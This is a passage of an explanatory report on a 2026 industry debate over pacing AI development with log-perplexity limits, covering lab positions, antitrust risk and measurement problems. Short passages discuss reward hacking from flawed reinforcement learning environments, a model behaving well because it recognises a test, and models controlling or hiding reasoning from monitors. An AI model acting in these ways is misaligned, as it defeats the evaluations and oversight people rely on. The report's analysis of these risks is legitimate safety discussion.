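Wang replied to Favreau about five and a half hours after posting the essay. He repeated that "this path is not inevitable" and said that Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" to make sure each step was safe. After the backlash, he also pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories, including Meta's own, to devote "the vast majority of compute" to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

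The reply has more to do with pacing than the essay does. The delay was real restraint, because holding back a product gives rivals time to catch up. But Meta delayed a launch, and a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it. A perplexity limit would apply earlier, during training.

Zuckerberg's call is the closest Meta has come to supporting a common limit. Laboratories that followed it would have less computing power for the research that makes AI better at AI research. It would also cover post-training, which perplexity misses. But it limits the share of computing power used for self-improvement, not capability. A company that kept self-improvement to 10% of its computing power could double the amount it used by doubling its data centers. If better methods also made each chip twice as productive, the effective amount would quadruple.

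The second of those doublings is a realistic concern. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted in a personal capacity in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of computing power. Tenobrus isn't sure perplexity is the right metric for pacing but considers it much better than computing power alone. Perplexity falls with both more computing power and better methods, at least in pretraining.

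Zuckerberg's rule would also be hard to check. "The vast majority" could mean 70% or 95%, and much of the work that improves a product for customers also improves the model. An outside auditor would need detailed data on how the company used its chips. Kahn reports that when METR studied Anthropic, the company did not let it compare the computing power used for capabilities research with that used for safety research. Meta would have to disclose more than Anthropic did for outsiders to know whether it was following its own advice.

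### Meta's earlier position on pacing

In August, Meta looked like the company least likely to join an agreement on pacing. PYMNTS's headline about OpenAI's slowdown that month contrasted OpenAI slowing down with Meta speeding up. On 10 August, Zuckerberg had published "The Future is for Everyone", an essay in which he wrote that superintelligence was a few years away. He was surprised that AI developers talked about their own work in terms so "filled with doom". He thought the greater danger was that a few companies would control the technology, and that the best protection was to give it to everyone. Platformer reads the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from Altman and Amodei, who had both spent years warning that AI could be destructive. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a harsher review on Jeremy Daly's website, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

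In September, Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call for a global slowdown, as Sunil recalls, though he signed the White House Accord at the end of the month. In October, Fortune judged that Meta's new models had ended hopes of pacing. This judgment was too final, since OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits a month later. But Fortune identified a real difficulty, because a company has less reason to keep slowing down when a large competitor is not.

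Zuckerberg's argument about concentration is a serious objection to common limits. If a few leading laboratories decide how capable a model may be and what anyone must do to exceed that level, they gain considerable power over everyone else, and Pachocki did not say who should judge. Sola raises the same concern about Wang's essay. An AI can outperform people and still depend on whoever owns its servers, so society could lose control to a handful of companies even if it never hands control to a machine.

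However, a common limit would restrain the leading laboratories first. Laboratories whose base models are further from the limit could keep training until they reached it, which would narrow the gap. If Meta is behind OpenAI in pretraining, a limit that applied equally to both would help Meta catch up. The fear of concentration is therefore a good reason to want an independent judge, but a weaker reason to refuse a limit altogether.

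Wang's essay fits this background better than the idea of an alliance with OpenAI. His hope for a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment" is close to Zuckerberg's theme, but he is more alarmed than Zuckerberg was in the August essay. Zuckerberg had written that he did not understand why people who expected AI to make humanity largely irrelevant would rush to build it. Three months later Wang, the head of Zuckerberg's superintelligence laboratory, found it hard to imagine people staying in control of such a system.

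Meta expects capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, mostly because of AI infrastructure. Lichtenberg notes that the company has raised the bottom of that range at every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion.

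## Did any other laboratory signal that it would join?

Anthropic came closest to joining. On 4 December it published its own log-perplexity scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but it did not commit to a limit on perplexity. Reports on the debate up to 7 December name no other laboratory that went as far.

| Company | Published perplexity figures | Endorsed the metric | Endorsed a shared limit | Other restraint |
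|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, on 4 December | As one measure among several | Legal limits in general, but no commitment to a perplexity limit | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research |
| Google DeepMind | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
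| Microsoft | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
| Leading Chinese developers | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
| Meta | No statement found | No statement found | No limit on capability; Zuckerberg wants laboratories to devote most computing power to customers | Had earlier delayed the launch of its Muse model |

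Most reports focus on OpenAI and Anthropic and could easily have omitted a remark by someone at Google or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The four rows without a statement therefore suggest that these companies made no prominent commitment, not that they refused.

### Calls on rivals to publish

On 22 November, within hours of Pachocki's announcement, people outside OpenAI began asking its competitors for the same figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would "follow suit" and called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

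Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, named Anthropic and Google in his appeal. He did not mind if different companies' scores were not comparable at first, because each company's scores from one model to the next would still show how fast it was progressing. A laboratory could meet this request with the private test it already uses.

Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspected that METR, an outside organization, had already seen Anthropic's perplexity scores. METR had studied the pace of research at Anthropic, and the public version of its report is redacted. Calvin guessed that the full version contains the scores, because they are an obvious thing to check when judging whether progress is accelerating. He stressed that he had no private information. Anthropic later decided to publish its scores, but that does not settle whether METR had seen them.

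Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had stated a preference for capability evaluations, which test what a finished model can do, without naming a concrete measure. The measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* would not have satisfied him, because they describe how a laboratory works rather than what a particular model can do. They are the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

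### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, the day Mowshowitz's article appeared, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel to his September essay. It outlines a law for the most advanced AI that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally.

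Amodei presents his essay as the next step in his own plan, and Lotz (2026) reports it that way in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, without mentioning OpenAI's proposal. The essay therefore does not seem to be an answer to Pachocki.

Amodei also prefers to measure capabilities directly instead of using perplexity. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, describes his approach as blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Pachocki's proposal has a similar structure, since it also requires developers to meet a condition before going further. But Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's training or release, whereas Pachocki asked companies to make a commitment.

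Anthropic had meanwhile moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had decided that it needed this time mainly to align the models better and to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that no actual or suspected incident prompted the delay.

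The delay resembles a common limit applied to one company, because Anthropic delayed pretraining until it meets a safety condition. Pachocki gave better monitoring as an example of a condition, but Amodei's passage does not specify the standard Anthropic set, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in January whether the company has met it. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the training run can use any better methods found during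 the delay.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, objects that Anthropic delayed a training run and also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Moving researchers could slow the search for better methods, which a delay in pretraining barely affects.

Lifland thinks more highly of Anthropic's other restraint, a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei suggests that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

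The AI Futures Project estimated how far each waiting period would postpone two milestones:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for 60 to 90 days are based on the generous assumption that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A waiting period has more effect than a single late training run because it recurs with each new model and slows the loop in which AI helps build better AI.

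Unlike a common limit, a waiting period ends after a fixed number of days whether or not monitoring has improved. A company can more easily adopt one alone because it knows in advance how long it will have to wait. The fixed length also makes a waiting period a weaker safeguard if the difficult problems take years to solve.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate. On perplexity, OpenAI set the example and Anthropic followed it within two weeks.

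### Anthropic's reply to OpenAI

Jared Kaplan answered Pachocki directly for Anthropic. He wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing" and released Anthropic's pretraining scores in return for OpenAI's. The table lists some of these scores as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A higher score means a more capable model.

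| Anthropic model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The scores go back to Claude 1, which had a log-perplexity of 0.313 in March 2023. They are far below OpenAI's, but Anthropic tests its models on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, therefore notes that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

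Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool and considers it a better sign of capability than the total computing power used in a training run, because better algorithms now account for most of the progress. California's and New York's AI laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify the most advanced models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, so a developer could stay at the frontier without ever crossing that threshold.

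But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using log-perplexity as a limit. One is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but their capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower log-perplexity of 0.876 but a capability score of only 137, so it would have crossed a limit of 0.89 while the more capable o3 would not. This supports Kaplan's point well, although Anthropic's capability tests used the public configurations of OpenAI's models and the best internal configurations of Claude models. That difference matters much less for comparisons among OpenAI's own models than for comparisons between companies.

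Kaplan also thinks developers could game the metric at almost no cost, because customers pay for the finished model, not its log-perplexity.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If a developer designs a reward badly, the model can learn to increase its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a short Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

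Kaplan cites automated audits of four models that went through post-training together as evidence that better pretraining can make a model safer. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, and the models with stronger base models scored lower. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

Kaplan rightly calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, and a model that recognizes a test can behave well because it is being tested. Better pretraining and better test recognition would therefore produce the same pattern, and four models from one company are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

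This is the main disagreement between the two chief scientists. Pachocki worries about better base models because they can do more reasoning without writing it out. Kaplan accepts that this happens, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its chain of thought on request better than earlier models could. He replies that the models that monitor for bad behavior will also improve with pretraining. That improvement would help a monitor recognize a disguised plan, but not read reasoning that the other model never wrote down. To detect unwritten reasoning, developers would need a method that examines a network's internal activity.

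Kaplan would keep log-perplexity as an early warning, and would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the laboratories to test models that the public has not seen. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to such evaluators. If so, the evaluators could eventually check whether each company was respecting a limit.

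These measures could also help Anthropic decide which models "advance the frontier" and are therefore subject to its waiting period, which it will need some way to do. Log-perplexity can be measured as soon as pretraining ends, while a capability score requires the finished model.

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer than 机器之心 suggests when it describes their exchange as a clash between two approaches. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections apply mostly to a simpler proposal than the one Pachocki made. The companies differ more in commitment, since neither 凤凰网科技 nor The Rupture Brief reports a score at which Anthropic would stop or a date for agreeing on one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Anthropic worries laboratories would use the time at a limit to find better ways of training models.

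Some of the same objections apply to Anthropic's own delay. Anthropic held back pretraining while other research continued, which gives a company an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Six weeks is too short for this to matter much, but if Anthropic extended the delay, Kaplan's argument would become a reason to restrain reinforcement learning as well.

On 7 December, three days after Kaplan's reply, The Rupture Brief quoted Pachocki telling *MIT Technology Review*, "We must establish a stopping point."

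### Google, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese developers

After Anthropic published its scores, a post reproduced by 机器之心 called on Google to do the same. Google's scores would show whether progress in pretraining had also accelerated at a third leading laboratory. Google had signed the White House Accord in September, but the promise to work on shared standards did not oblige it to publish such scores.

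xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had responded favorably to Amodei's first essay in September and signed the accord. Both actions show some sympathy for pacing, but they came before OpenAI's proposal and therefore cannot count as support for it. Microsoft was not among the companies whose executives signed.

The Chinese developers did not sign either. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Joining might barely restrict the Chinese developers at first, because a laboratory half a year behind would not immediately reach a limit set just beyond OpenAI's newest model. The American companies would be taking a bigger risk, because they could lose their lead within a year if they stopped at a limit and their Chinese competitors did not join.

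For this reason, an agreement among American companies could probably hold only briefly. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei's September plan included coordination with China, but he also insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He calls a general stop "infeasible and undesirable".

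### The cost in secrecy

A laboratory that publishes its scores shows its rivals how quickly its pretraining is improving. 机器之心 calls the curve of these scores one of a laboratory's most sensitive secrets, since it reflects the quality of the company's data, model design and algorithms. Anthropic's figures included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Rivals could see that in August Anthropic already had a model with a log-perplexity of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2, its strongest released model in early December.

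OpenAI can see how steeply Anthropic's curve falls, but because the test data is private, it cannot use the score of 0.225 to work out which company has the better base model. If all laboratories tested on the same text, a limit would be easier to apply, but a published score would reveal much more. A laboratory might therefore be willing to publish its own curve and still refuse to take a common test.

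Disclosure can also have commercial benefits. Anthropic had gone public in November, and by publishing its figures it showed investors and customers that it had a considerably stronger model in reserve. A laboratory with a disappointing curve would not get this benefit. If publication remains voluntary, the companies that are doing well may be the most willing to publish, and the public would then overestimate the industry's progress.

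### The antitrust obstacle

Even a laboratory that likes the proposal has a legal reason to be careful about supporting it in public. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back better products could fall under it, even if the companies' motive was safety.

Four paying users of AI services filed a proposed class action on 18 September in a federal court in Northern California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Musk's SpaceX) coordinated to slow AI development. The alleged harm, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), is that paying subscribers would get a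 less capable product.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They cite Amodei, who wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman, who said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for a slowdown is not enough to show that. If Google or xAI had publicly promised in November to join OpenAI's limits, the plaintiffs would have had much stronger evidence.

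The lawsuit may help explain why Google and xAI kept quiet, although neither is reported to have given that reason. It is a weaker explanation for Microsoft's silence, since Microsoft is not a defendant. Anthropic is a defendant, but it still published its scores and offered to collaborate.

Kaplan may have had this caution in mind when he restated the proposal as limits that laboratories could adopt "individually". A company that decides alone to stop at a certain score has made no agreement with a competitor, even if others later choose the same score. The legal risk rises if companies negotiate the score or promise to stop only if their rivals do. But a laboratory would want such a conditional promise if it feared stopping while others continued. Individual limits are the legally safest form of Pachocki's proposal, but they give each company the least assurance that the others will stop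 too.

A government waiver would remove much of this difficulty. Without one, publishing scores and agreeing on how to measure them would probably be less legally risky for the laboratories than jointly promising to stop training at a particular score.

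## What did researchers make of the published numbers?

Most researchers who commented thanked OpenAI for publishing its scores, including several who doubted that laboratories should use perplexity to decide when to stop. They disagreed more about what the curve means, particularly its steep fall in 2026.

### Praise for the disclosure

Tenobrus wrote that OpenAI had recently released "an absolutely incredible amount of data" of great value to the public. In an early version of his commentary on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz cited METR as confirming that OpenAI had given something up by disclosing it. He later credited the statement to Tenobrus, who had been speaking personally. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, called the figures "great and rare transparency". Anthropic's Kaplan described Pachocki's essay as "a valuable contribution".

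Only some of these people also supported a limit. Ajeya Cotra, who came closest, was "very glad" that OpenAI had published the scores, but she supported limits based on perplexity as part of "many potential pacing regimes", without saying whether any particular regime would be good. Tenobrus had doubts about the metric, Daniel Kokotajlo did not mention limits in his message of thanks, and Raschka wrote only about pretraining. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, but thinks it misses "at least half the picture" by itself.

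### The curve, model by model

OpenAI's score improved a good deal from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then hardly at all up to GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025. The exception is GPT-4.5, which predicted text noticeably better than the models released before and after it. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes this to the model's size.

The scores began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 only returned to about the level that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, had reached a year or so earlier. Later models scored well below that. Mowshowitz calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and an unreleased model scores lower still.

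Mowshowitz infers from the flat stretch that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The models became much more useful in those years, though their base models predicted text about equally well. Anthropic's comparison of GPT-4o with o3 supports this inference, and Lorica attributes much of o3's higher capability score to reinforcement learning. The matching log-perplexities of GPT-4o and o1 also suggest that OpenAI built both on the same base model or very similar ones. OpenAI may therefore have been reusing base models during part of the flat stretch, rather than training new ones without success.

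A flat score also doesn't prove that pretraining methods stood still. GPT-4o predicted text about as well as GPT-4, but OpenAI charged developers far less to use it. OpenAI may have used some of its improvements to make models cheaper to run instead of better at prediction. Cheaper models would have helped post-training, because reinforcement learning requires running a model many times.

Raschka, by contrast, took the same chart as confirmation of his argument throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing and had merely become boring, since most of the attention went to reinforcement learning and to the software that lets models act as agents. OpenAI's figures clearly confirm his view for 2026 but support it less well for 2025, when the curve is almost level apart from GPT-4.5. Anthropic's scores, which appeared two weeks later, are better evidence for his view of that period. According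 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR found that Anthropic's log-perplexity had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

Raschka also wanted to see the same chart with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would help to show why the scores fell, which the published chart cannot do. The points would lie along a single smooth curve if GPT-6.2 scored better than GPT-5.2 only because OpenAI used far more computing power, but the newer models would lie below that curve if OpenAI had found better methods.

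### How steep is the fall?

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

The figure of seven is uncertain because the fit has four adjustable numbers (the starting level, the two slopes and the date of the bend) and only about a dozen models to determine them. The earlier slope is also so close to zero that a small change in it makes a large difference to the ratio. If the scores had fallen by 0.015 a year before the bend instead of 0.022, the later decline would have been about ten times as fast. Techkoll reports that METR's own estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, but even the lowest estimate means the decline became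 much steeper.

### Toby Ord's doubts

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of how OpenAI had measured it. He was also concerned that OpenAI used code as the test text. Recent models are trained more heavily on code than older ones were, so a test on code could overstate their general ability. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that can still improve a model. If a developer increased this amount, its model might become much better at predicting code but no better at predicting novels, and OpenAI's chart would show the improvement as general progress.

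This could easily exaggerate the decline. It is a less convincing explanation of the bend, since OpenAI would have had to move towards code rather suddenly around the beginning of 2026. Tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download, also provide some evidence against it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the type of test text mattered little, though OpenAI may have changed its training data in ways that those models' developers did not.

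Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact but accepts that it could be. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small, but the small size probably didn't produce the bend by chance. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would move all the scores in the same direction and leave most of the difference between models intact. The larger risk is that the sample is unrepresentative. If it contains only a few kinds of program, the curve could exaggerate progress by tracking how well OpenAI's models have learned those kinds. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing scores for the same 13 models on other text, such as fiction or scientific papers.

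A tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have distorted the chart, but it came too early to explain a bend in 2026.

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check, because any peculiarity of OpenAI's test data would not affect them. METR thinks Anthropic's log-perplexity also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. By a rough calculation, Anthropic's scores improved by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by about 0.031 a year from then until the unreleased model of November 2026. So there was probably some acceleration at both companies. But Anthropic tests on code too, so its figures cannot resolve Ord's second objection.

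### A backlog or a lasting acceleration?

Even if the bend in METR's curve is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. It could then apply two years of accumulated human research and train several larger models in quick succession, using computing power it had not been using fully. Greg Brockman had described Spud, an OpenAI model, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when the curve bends.

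gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a larger run and could have overlapped several. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation and criticizes METR's report for leaving it out.

The two explanations imply different forecasts. A company can work through a backlog only once, after which its scores should improve more slowly again. If AI systems are finding the improvements themselves, the decline could continue or become steeper. The flat stretch before 2026 supports gw's explanation, since a company that had fallen behind would show that pattern, and so does Anthropic's steadier curve. But both explanations could be partly right, since OpenAI's researchers have said that Codex helped with GPT-6.2 Astra.

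The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index both measure finished models, and neither shows a bend that matches OpenAI's. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason. Models differ both in how well their base model predicts text and in how well they use many tokens of output, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so OpenAI's models could have kept improving at a steady rate, first mainly by making better use of long outputs and later with more help from better pretraining.

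METR presents this as a possible explanation in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. Ord's suspicion would also explain the mismatch, because a bend that exists only in the measurement would not appear in other tests. However, OpenAI found that unwritten reasoning improved as pretraining loss fell. This fits METR's explanation better, because getting better only at predicting OpenAI's code would not obviously improve unwritten reasoning.

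An earlier case shows how a change in one company's trend could be mistaken for a change across the field. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page that began in 2024 and includes comments from 2026, compares the capability trends of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist sees a similar speed-up that reached each company at a different time, though someone who looked only at whichever company was ahead might see two successive accelerations of the whole field. nostalgebraist also asks whether Anthropic sped up later simply because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

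### What readers concluded about speed

Mowshowitz thinks the scores should make people more confident that AI capabilities are accelerating and will probably keep doing so. But OpenAI's curve is stronger evidence of acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining than in AI generally. The capability indexes had been rising quickly for some time and did not rise faster when the curve bent.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and how soon OpenAI reaches that range depends heavily on whether the new rate of improvement lasts. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the same gains would take 2.7 and 3.6 years. Laboratories that want to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them would be unwise to count on the slower rate.

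### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart's vertical axis. He argued that people matched the values with abilities only after seeing what the models could do, but he did not dispute the measurements.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose a threshold in advance. In 2023, a regulator who knew the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not have known that important mathematical results would begin at about 0.76. Nobody would have known that a limit of 0.75 would come too late to hold back that ability, or that a limit of 0.85 would stop OpenAI well before it. The flat stretch makes the problem worse, because models with similar scores had very different abilities. Even with a complete record of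 past models, a regulator could not match each score to a single set of abilities.

Pachocki's forecast is more modest than the one Yudkowsky says nobody made, since it gives a window but no particular abilities. That partly answers the objection, because laboratories can prepare to test a model thoroughly without knowing what they will find. But it does not show that the window is in the right place. The values he links to new abilities are about 0.08, 0.11 and 0.04 apart. If the next gap were 0.04, new abilities would appear at about 0.72, before a model reached his window, while a gap of 0.11 would put them at about 0.65, after the model had passed through it.

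Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a stronger argument against trusting any particular number than against having a limit. If nobody knows at what score the next dangerous ability will appear, a developer has reason to set the first limit close to its current score and move it in small steps, testing thoroughly at each one. The developer would not need to predict where the danger begins, but laboratories would have to stop more often, sometimes when the next model would have been harmless.

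## Can perplexity be compared between laboratories, and can it be gamed?

Laboratories can compare their scores if they test on the same text and divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. But developers have several easy ways to make a model look worse at prediction than it is.

The need for a common unit came up within hours of Pachocki's essay. David Manheim, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Davidmanheim, warned on 22 November that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Splitting text into more tokens lowers the log-perplexity per token, so a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the threshold than they are. Two weeks later, Anthropic published a score of 0.313 for Claude 1, a chatbot from March 2023. Comparing that score directly with OpenAI's would be misleading, because it would put Claude 1 far beyond Pachocki's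 window of 0.68 to 0.70.

### Why more tokens mean a lower score

Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so it depends on how many tokens a text is split into. Suppose a model gives the word "banana" a probability of 0.25. If the word is a single token, its loss is 1.386. Another tokenizer might split it into "ban" and "ana". If "ban" is as hard to predict as the whole word was, and "ana" is then almost certain, the total loss is still about 1.386, but the average over the two tokens is about 0.693.

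Suppose two models predict a 4,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). One model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, giving a loss of 0.80 nats per token. The other's splits it into 1,300, giving about 0.62. Under a limit of 0.68 nats per token, the second developer would already have had to stop, while the first could keep improving its model. To treat both alike, the limit for the second model would have to be about 0.52.

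Real tokenizers differ by more than this. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a July 2026 blog post by a company that sells an AI website builder, counts the tokens in one 2,888-character file of TypeScript code. The last column of the table gives the calculated score each model would get if it predicted the file exactly as well as a GPT-5 model with a log-perplexity of 0.80.

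| Tokenizer | Tokens in the file | Log-perplexity for equal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.x | 681 | 0.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 0.69 |
| Claude, older tokenizer | 898 | 0.61 |
| Claude, newest tokenizer | 1,178 | 0.46 |

If all the models predicted equally well, the Claude models would have crossed a limit of 0.68, Gemini would be close to it and GPT would be far from it. This order comes from only one file, which is a small sample, but it supports Manheim's point that an unadjusted limit would favor OpenAI.

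No single factor would convert perplexity scores between tokenizers, because the ratio of token counts depends on the text. Claude's newest tokenizer produces 1.73 times as many tokens as GPT's from the TypeScript file, but only about 1.4 times as many from English prose. Converting a score therefore requires counting the tokens in the test text.

### Scoring by the character

The repair is simple once those counts are available:

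loss per character = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / number of characters

For the 4,000-character passage, the first model scores 0.80 × 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.20, and the second scores 0.615 × 1,300 / 4,000, which is also 0.20. Instead of characters, researchers often divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text. A character of ordinary program code takes one byte, while a Chinese character usually takes three. The choice doesn't affect how models rank when they are all tested on the same text, because every model's total is divided by the same number.

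*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the same idea to put one model's score on another's scale. It multiplies that model's log-perplexity by its number of tokens for the test text to get the total loss, then divides by the other model's number of tokens for the same text. The method works for any model that predicts tokens and requires no changes to the model.

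It still involves a small approximation. A model could produce the word "banana" as one token or as several shorter ones, and the true probability of the word is the sum of the probabilities of all these token sequences. The usual score counts only the sequence the tokenizer chose, so it slightly overstates the loss. Cao and Rimell proposed adding up the alternatives in 2021, but *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* notes that this takes much more computation. For a limit, the approximation probably matters little compared with the gaps in the table.

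### Both companies have changed tokenizers

Scores from a single company can have the same problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched from a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens (cl100k) to one with about 200,000 (o200k), and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary contains more long tokens, so the same text usually takes fewer tokens, and the score per token goes up.

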